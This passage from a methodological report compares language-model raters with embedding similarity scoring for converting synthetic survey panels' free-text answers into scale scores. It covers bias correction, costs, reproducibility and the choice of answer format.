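The correction removes similarity scoring's main advantage. The choice between methods then depends on error variance, because scattered errors make a bias harder to measure. With error variance *v* and *m* labelled texts, the correction adds a standard error of √(*v*/*m*). Keeping this to 0.05 points would take about 85 labelled texts for Claude and about 350 for similarity scoring. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that with an accurate enough judge, a corrected estimate can vary less than one based on human labels alone.

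Here too, the labelled texts should be a random sample of the panel's own answers. Claude's bias was about −0.10 on the human-written answers and −0.23 on answers it wrote itself, so a correction learned from the human-written answers would have removed less than half of the bias on Claude's own. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the checks it proposes would not detect this kind of mismatch between the labelled texts and the texts being scored, and that corrections based on small labelled sets can be unstable.

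### Independence and its price

Vera Pichardo values similarity scoring for its independence rather than its accuracy. An embedding model works differently from the model that wrote the text, so it should not share that model's tendencies. He adds that the two models may still have learned from much of the same web text and so could share some errors.

His results allow a rough check. When two scorers rate the same texts, the variance of the difference between their scores equals the sum of their error variances minus twice the covariance of their errors. The differences between Claude's ratings and the similarity scores had a variance of 0.98 (a standard deviation of 0.99). The two error variances sum to 1.08, so the errors have a covariance of 0.05 and a correlation of about 0.12. Claude's and GPT-4o's errors have a correlation of about 0.7, so similarity scoring was far more independent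 of Claude than a second language model was.

Models with different designs can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. When one of them, Jev, was confidently wrong about a graded criterion, language models gave the same answer 96% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. At least one of the two decision models was built from a language model, so they may resemble rater models more than embeddings do.

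The similarity scores' errors were nearly independent of Claude's, but the scores were so noisy that combining them with Claude's ratings helped little. With both biases corrected, a simple average of Claude's rating and the similarity score would have an error variance of 0.30, worse than Claude's 0.21 alone. The best weighting gives similarity scoring about a sixth of the weight and lowers the variance to 0.19. The best weighting of Claude and GPT-4o also gives 0.19, because GPT-4o is more accurate than similarity scoring but its errors are more closely related to Claude's.

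The noise also weakens analyses that relate one answer to another. Suppose people's true ratings on two questions each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.50, and the scoring errors are unrelated to the ratings and to each other. Claude's scores would then correlate at about 0.41 and the similarity scores at about 0.27.

Vera Pichardo proposes using the language model as the main rater and similarity scoring as a check, with a person reviewing any answer on which the two differ by more than one point. In his data, this check would mostly catch errors in the similarity scores, since 10% of them were off by two points or more and Claude was never off by more than one. Claude's typical error was to rate a text one point too low. A correct similarity score would differ from that rating by only one point, which would not trigger a review.

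Human coders are a better independent check, because they can read what the text says and researchers can also use their ratings to correct for bias. A researcher with time to review 100 answers would learn more from a random sample of the panel than from the 100 on which the two methods disagree most. Similarity scoring is worth running alongside a rater on questions such as purchase intent, where two language models could share a downward bias and produce the same wrong average.

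## Cost, and when to ask a closed question instead

Embedding 100,000 short answers costs about ten cents, and having a small language model rate them costs about five dollars. At these prices, the choice between the two methods depends more on people's time than on computing costs, and it matters less than the choice between asking for free text and asking a closed question.

### A budget for 100,000 answers

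If a synthetic panel writes 100,000 answers of 50 tokens each, embedding all 5 million tokens with voyage-3.5-lite costs $0.10, at the price of $0.02 per million tokens that Vera Pichardo reports for early 2026. Voyage AI's *Pricing* still lists that price. The newer voyage-4-lite costs the same after the first 200 million tokens, which are free and enough for 40 such panels.

A rater model has to process its instructions again with every answer. If the instructions and examples take 400 tokens and each answer takes 50, the 100,000 calls for the whole panel use 45 million input tokens. At five tokens per reply, they also produce 0.5 million output tokens.

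Generating the answers also costs money, whichever method converts them to scores. The table assumes a 500-token prompt with the persona and a product description in text. It uses the December 2026 prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's listed prices from late September, before GPT-6.2.

| | Standard price | Batch price |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $7.50 | $3.75 |
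| Writing the answers, Claude Fable 5.2 | $600 | $300 |
| Embedding, voyage-3.5-lite | $0.10 | |
| Rating, Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $4.75 | $2.38 |
| Rating, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $47.50 | $23.75 |
| Rating, Claude Fable 5.2 | $380 | $190 |
| Rating, GPT-6 Astra | $475 | $237.50 |

Batch prices apply when the researcher submits many requests together and can wait for the results. Token counts for the same text differ somewhat between models, so all these figures are approximate.

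A large rater costs about 80 to 100 times as much as a small one. The older Haiku 4.5 came close to the estimated ceiling on human-written answers, so it makes sense to try a small model first and pay for a larger one only if the labelled sample shows a clear gain. Reasoning also raises the price. With 200 tokens of reasoning before each rating, the bill would be about $15 for Haiku 5.5 and $1,180 for Fable 5.2.

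Prompt caching can cut these costs, but the shared part of the current prompt is too short for it. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges much less when later calls reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the stored part must be at least 512 tokens long on Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and the calls here share only 400.

Lengthening the prompt would therefore reduce the cost. If the researcher adds 112 tokens of further examples and puts the answer last, each call to Fable 5.2 is charged at $0.20 per million tokens for the 512-token stored prompt and at the full $8 only for the answer. The total falls from $380 to about $70, or to $35 if the calls are sent as a batch and all of them use the stored prompt. On Haiku 4.5 the minimum is 4,096 tokens, and lengthening the prompt that far would save nothing.

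Writing the answers usually costs more than rating them. If Fable 5.2 writes them and Haiku 5.5 rates them, rating accounts for less than 1% of the total cost. Asking each synthetic respondent all the questions in one call can reduce the cost of writing, because the model reads the persona only once. Kreutner and colleagues tried this with 16 questions that asked respondents to rate their feelings towards social groups from 0 to 100. For Llama 3.3 70B, input fell from 4,288 tokens per person to 723, and the full run took 1 hour 35 minutes instead of 3 hours 22 minutes.

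The match with human subgroups also improved by about 8% for that model, although a small Gemma model did better with separate questions. These results come from closed questions. With free text, if one answer praises a product, the model's next answer may repeat that praise, so the shortcut should be tested before use.

### The cost of people's time

Both methods need a human-labelled sample. If two people each spend 30 seconds on 300 answers, that is five hours of work, or $150 at $30 an hour. Drafting and checking six sets of reference statements for similarity scoring might take a day ($240), and writing a rater prompt with examples might take half a day ($120). These times are guesses, but the labour costs are much larger than the difference in computing costs. Similarity scoring saves $4.65 per 100,000 answers, so it would need about 2.6 million answers to recover the extra $120.

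The balance changes if many surveys use the same statements, as with the generic purchase statements of Maier and colleagues. But the labelled texts for a bias correction cost more with similarity scoring, about $175 for 350 texts compared with $43 for 85 texts with Claude.

### Repeating the scoring later

Similarity scoring is easy to revise. A researcher who has saved the embeddings of the answers can change the formula or the temperature without any new model calls, and new reference statements cost almost nothing to embed. Changing a rater's prompt, by contrast, means rating every answer again. The embeddings of 100,000 answers, at 1,024 numbers each, take up about 400 megabytes.

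Repeating a study years later is harder because providers withdraw both rater and embedding models. MongoDB, which owns Voyage AI, moved voyage-3.5-lite to "legacy" status on 15 January 2026, while Vera Pichardo was still running his experiments. The model still works, and MongoDB promises to wait at least 18 months before retiring a legacy model. But that promise doesn't cover the older Voyage AI service or how closely the replacement's scores will match the original ones.

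Embeddings from different models are generally not comparable, so a researcher who changes models has to embed the answers and statements again. The Voyage 4 models are an exception because their embeddings are compatible with one another. One of them also has open weights, so a researcher can keep a fixed copy of it, as with an open-weight rater.

Hosted raters can change without the researcher noticing. Vera Pichardo requested Claude by a dated version name but GPT-4o by a general name that points to whatever version OpenAI currently serves. Providers can also retire a model soon after releasing it. Anthropic has already retired Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, from its own service. Custom-trained raters carry the same risk if a provider hosts them. OpenAI is closing its training service and will keep existing custom models running only until it withdraws the models they are built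 on.

The most important thing to save is the text of the answers, because any later method can score them again. Vera Pichardo tags each answer with the models, settings and version of the method that produced its score. A fuller record would include:

- for each answer, the question, the persona, the writing model's exact version and the date;
- for a rater, the full prompt, the model version, the temperature, the raw reply and any token probabilities;
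- for similarity scoring, the reference statements, the embedding model, any query and document settings, the formula and the raw similarities.

When a model has to change during a repeated survey, the old and new versions should both score the same labelled texts first. If the new rater scores them 0.10 points higher on average, scores in the next wave will rise by about that much even if the answers stay the same. In the purchase surveys, such a rise would be at least half the standard deviation of the human product means.

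### Using both methods on the same answers

Since similarity scoring adds little to the cost, a researcher could run both methods. Vera Pichardo suggests taking the rater's score as the main result and sending an answer to a person when its two scores differ by more than one point. Pichardo reports no test of this procedure.

His error rates on Claude's texts were 27% for Claude's ratings and 50% for similarity scoring. If the two methods' errors were unrelated, and similarity scoring gave scores that were too high as often as too low, the two methods' scores would differ by two or more points on roughly 14% of texts.

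For 100,000 answers, that means 14,000 reviews. At 30 seconds each, the reviews would take about 117 hours and cost $3,500, far more than everything else in a budget based on small models. Claude's rating would be wrong on about half of the reviewed answers, so the check finds answers that are harder than average to rate. But it would catch only about 7,000 of Claude's 27,000 errors and reduce Claude's bias from −0.23 to about −0.17. The $43 bias correction would improve the mean more.

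The check works best on answers that one method has plainly misread. If a shopper writes "I wouldn't say no to it", the rater may score it 4 while the similarity method scores it 2, and the reviewer will usually choose the 4. The check misses most of the rater's one-point errors, any error that both methods share, and any wrong opinion that the text states clearly.

The threshold also depends on the similarity formula. Maier and colleagues' formula gave the body-wash answer a mean of 3.83. A rater score of 5 would trigger a review, even though both scores are favourable and 5 is a reasonable reading. Rounding the similarity score to 4 first would avoid this. Refusals need a separate rule, because the gap can't be calculated when the rater returns an X.

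The pattern of disagreements may be more useful than the individual cases. If one method's scores for a question are much higher on average than the other's, as the similarity scores were for ease, the researcher should check the reference statements before paying anyone to review answers. Vera Pichardo has published both sets of scores, so anyone could replace the estimate above with an exact count.

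### Closed answers against free text

This spending is necessary only if the researcher needs text. Ahnert and colleagues tested whether text is needed for simulated survey respondents with 32 million simulated answers, the largest comparison of answer formats covered here. They used ten open-weight models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to simulate participants in four political surveys. Three surveys asked how people had voted, in the United States in 2016 and in Germany in 2017 and 2025. The fourth asked 500 Americans seven questions about social and cultural change on a five-point scale.

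Three of the eight methods read token probabilities, and Ahnert and colleagues advise against all three. The other five were:

- choosing one option from a list;
- writing out some reasoning and then choosing an option, in the same reply;
- stating a probability for every option;
- writing free text, which the same model then assigned to one option;
- writing free text, which the same model then converted into a probability for every option.

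The next table compares these five with the most common token-probability method, which uses the probabilities of the first token. The values combine all four surveys and are in standard deviations, where higher is better.

| | Matching individuals | Stability when the answer list changes | Matching subgroup distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 1.54 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning, then choice | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
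| Stated probabilities | 1.44 | 0.66 | 1.43 |
| Text, then one option | 1.44 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Text, then probabilities | 1.27 | 0.93 | 1.10 |

The restricted formats, in the first three rows, did best overall. Choosing from a list, with or without reasoning, was best at predicting individuals, and stated probabilities gave the best subgroup distributions. But free text was nearly as good at predicting individuals, and it was more stable. For models with at least 32 billion parameters, agreement across the four versions of the answer list (Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance) was 0.76 with text and one option, 0.74 with a plain choice and 0.60 with stated probabilities.

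Free text was probably stable because its prompt did not list the options. The four versions either listed the options in full or gave them letters, in the original or reversed order, so these changes could affect only the second step. The lower figure for stated probabilities may exaggerate their instability. If the measure used only the most probable option, as the study's accuracy measure did, a shift in two options from 36% and 35% to 35% and 36% would count as a different answer.

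Free text also took orders of magnitude more GPU time than a plain choice. The gap depends on how much the model writes. At the hosted prices above, 100,000 plain choices from Fable 5.2 would cost about $420, and 100,000 answers of 50 tokens, rated by Haiku 5.5, would cost about $605. If each answer ran to 500 tokens, generating the answers would cost $2,400 before any rating. Researchers who want text can limit the cost by asking for a sentence or two.

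The 2025 German election survey, the one least likely to have been in the models' training data, is an exception that the combined results don't show. In that survey, free text converted into probabilities matched the subgroups slightly better than stated probabilities did, by about two percentage points of total variation distance (the share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match).

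### The Likert survey gives a different ranking

Election results are a poor guide to attitude scales, because a vote has no middle option and often follows from party loyalty. The five-point survey is closer to the questions whose answers rater models and similarity scoring convert to scale scores. The table shows the differences from first-token probabilities on that survey, with asterisks marking those that are statistically significant.

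| | Matching individuals (higher is better) | Distance from subgroup distributions (lower is better) | Matching the pattern across subgroups (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | +0.015 | +0.012* | +0.001 |
| Reasoning, then choice | +0.052* | −0.010* | +0.059* |
| Stated probabilities | +0.011 | −0.016* | +0.013 |
| Text, then one option | +0.037* | −0.001 | +0.047* |
| Text, then probabilities | +0.018* | −0.006 | +0.037* |

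The first column uses the macro F1 score. For each option, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that option that were right with the share of people who chose it that the model identified. Macro F1 weights all options equally, so a model can't score well by always predicting the most popular one. The second column adds up the gaps between cumulative distributions. The third uses distance correlation, which measures whether subgroups differ in the model's answers as they do in people's.

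On this survey, a plain choice did worse than free text on all three measures, and its subgroup distributions were the least accurate of all eight methods. One possible reason is that the models tend to choose the middle of the scale. Stated probabilities again came closest to the subgroup distributions, but free text better reproduced individuals' answers and the pattern across subgroups.

Having the model reason and then choose an answer beat both free-text methods in every column, although the study doesn't test whether those differences are significant. It also needs only one call and no conversion. The improvement on this survey may therefore have come from letting the model write before it chose an answer, rather than from having a second step interpret the text. The two models that were run with and without built-in reasoning also did better with it on this survey, though not consistently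 on the others.

All the gains in predicting individuals are small. In the study's regression, even the best combination of model and method has an estimated F1 of about 0.25, where perfect prediction would be 1. The survey also covered only seven questions, and the models tested are now far behind the leading ones.

Ahnert and colleagues' free text also differs from a synthetic shopper's reply because their prompt told the model to act as a political scientist predicting the response. The model could therefore analyze the person instead of answering in that person's voice. Ahnert and colleagues did not test similarity scoring, and Maier and colleagues did not test stated probabilities on their purchase surveys, so neither study compared the two most promising ways of getting a realistic distribution.

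### Asking for probabilities directly

The most obvious alternative to similarity scoring is to ask the model for the probability of each score, since both methods give a distribution for every simulated person. For the woman with a tight budget, the model might return 5% for a score of 1, 15% for 2, 30% for 3, 35% for 4 and 15% for 5. A program has to check that every option is present and that the numbers add up to 100%.

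Asking the model to state probabilities costs about as much as having it write a short text answer and needs neither reference statements nor a rater. It also avoids the spread that similarity scoring adds when the similarities are close together, although the model's distribution may be too wide or too narrow. Ahnert and colleagues found that stated probabilities did best among the methods that produce a distribution for each person, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and what each person chose. Stated probabilities may still be inaccurate for a new product, and they leave no text for a human coder to check.

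The choice of format should follow from what the study needs:

- To estimate how a group would spread over a scale, start with stated probabilities.
- To predict individual answers or differences between groups, start with reasoning followed by a choice.
- To rank products, include direct ratings in the test, since they sometimes ranked the purchase surveys' products as well as free text did.
- To study what a model says when people talk to it, use free text, because the text is the thing being measured.

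Free text is also useful when the researcher wants to read the objections or separate refusals from neutral answers. Even then, a closed question in a separate call can supply the numbers. The text and the number may not match, as happened with many models asked about politics, so the researcher should not present the text as the reason for the number.

Where human answers exist, a cheap pilot can settle which format to use. Asking 300 personas the same question in four formats (a choice, a choice with reasoning, stated probabilities, and short text) would cost about $7 with Fable 5.2, plus a few cents to convert the text into scores. Kreutner and colleagues' free software, QSTN, can run most of these formats and has an interface that requires no programming. The pilot should use people and questions that played no part in writing the prompts, and score each format on the measure the final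 analysis depends on.
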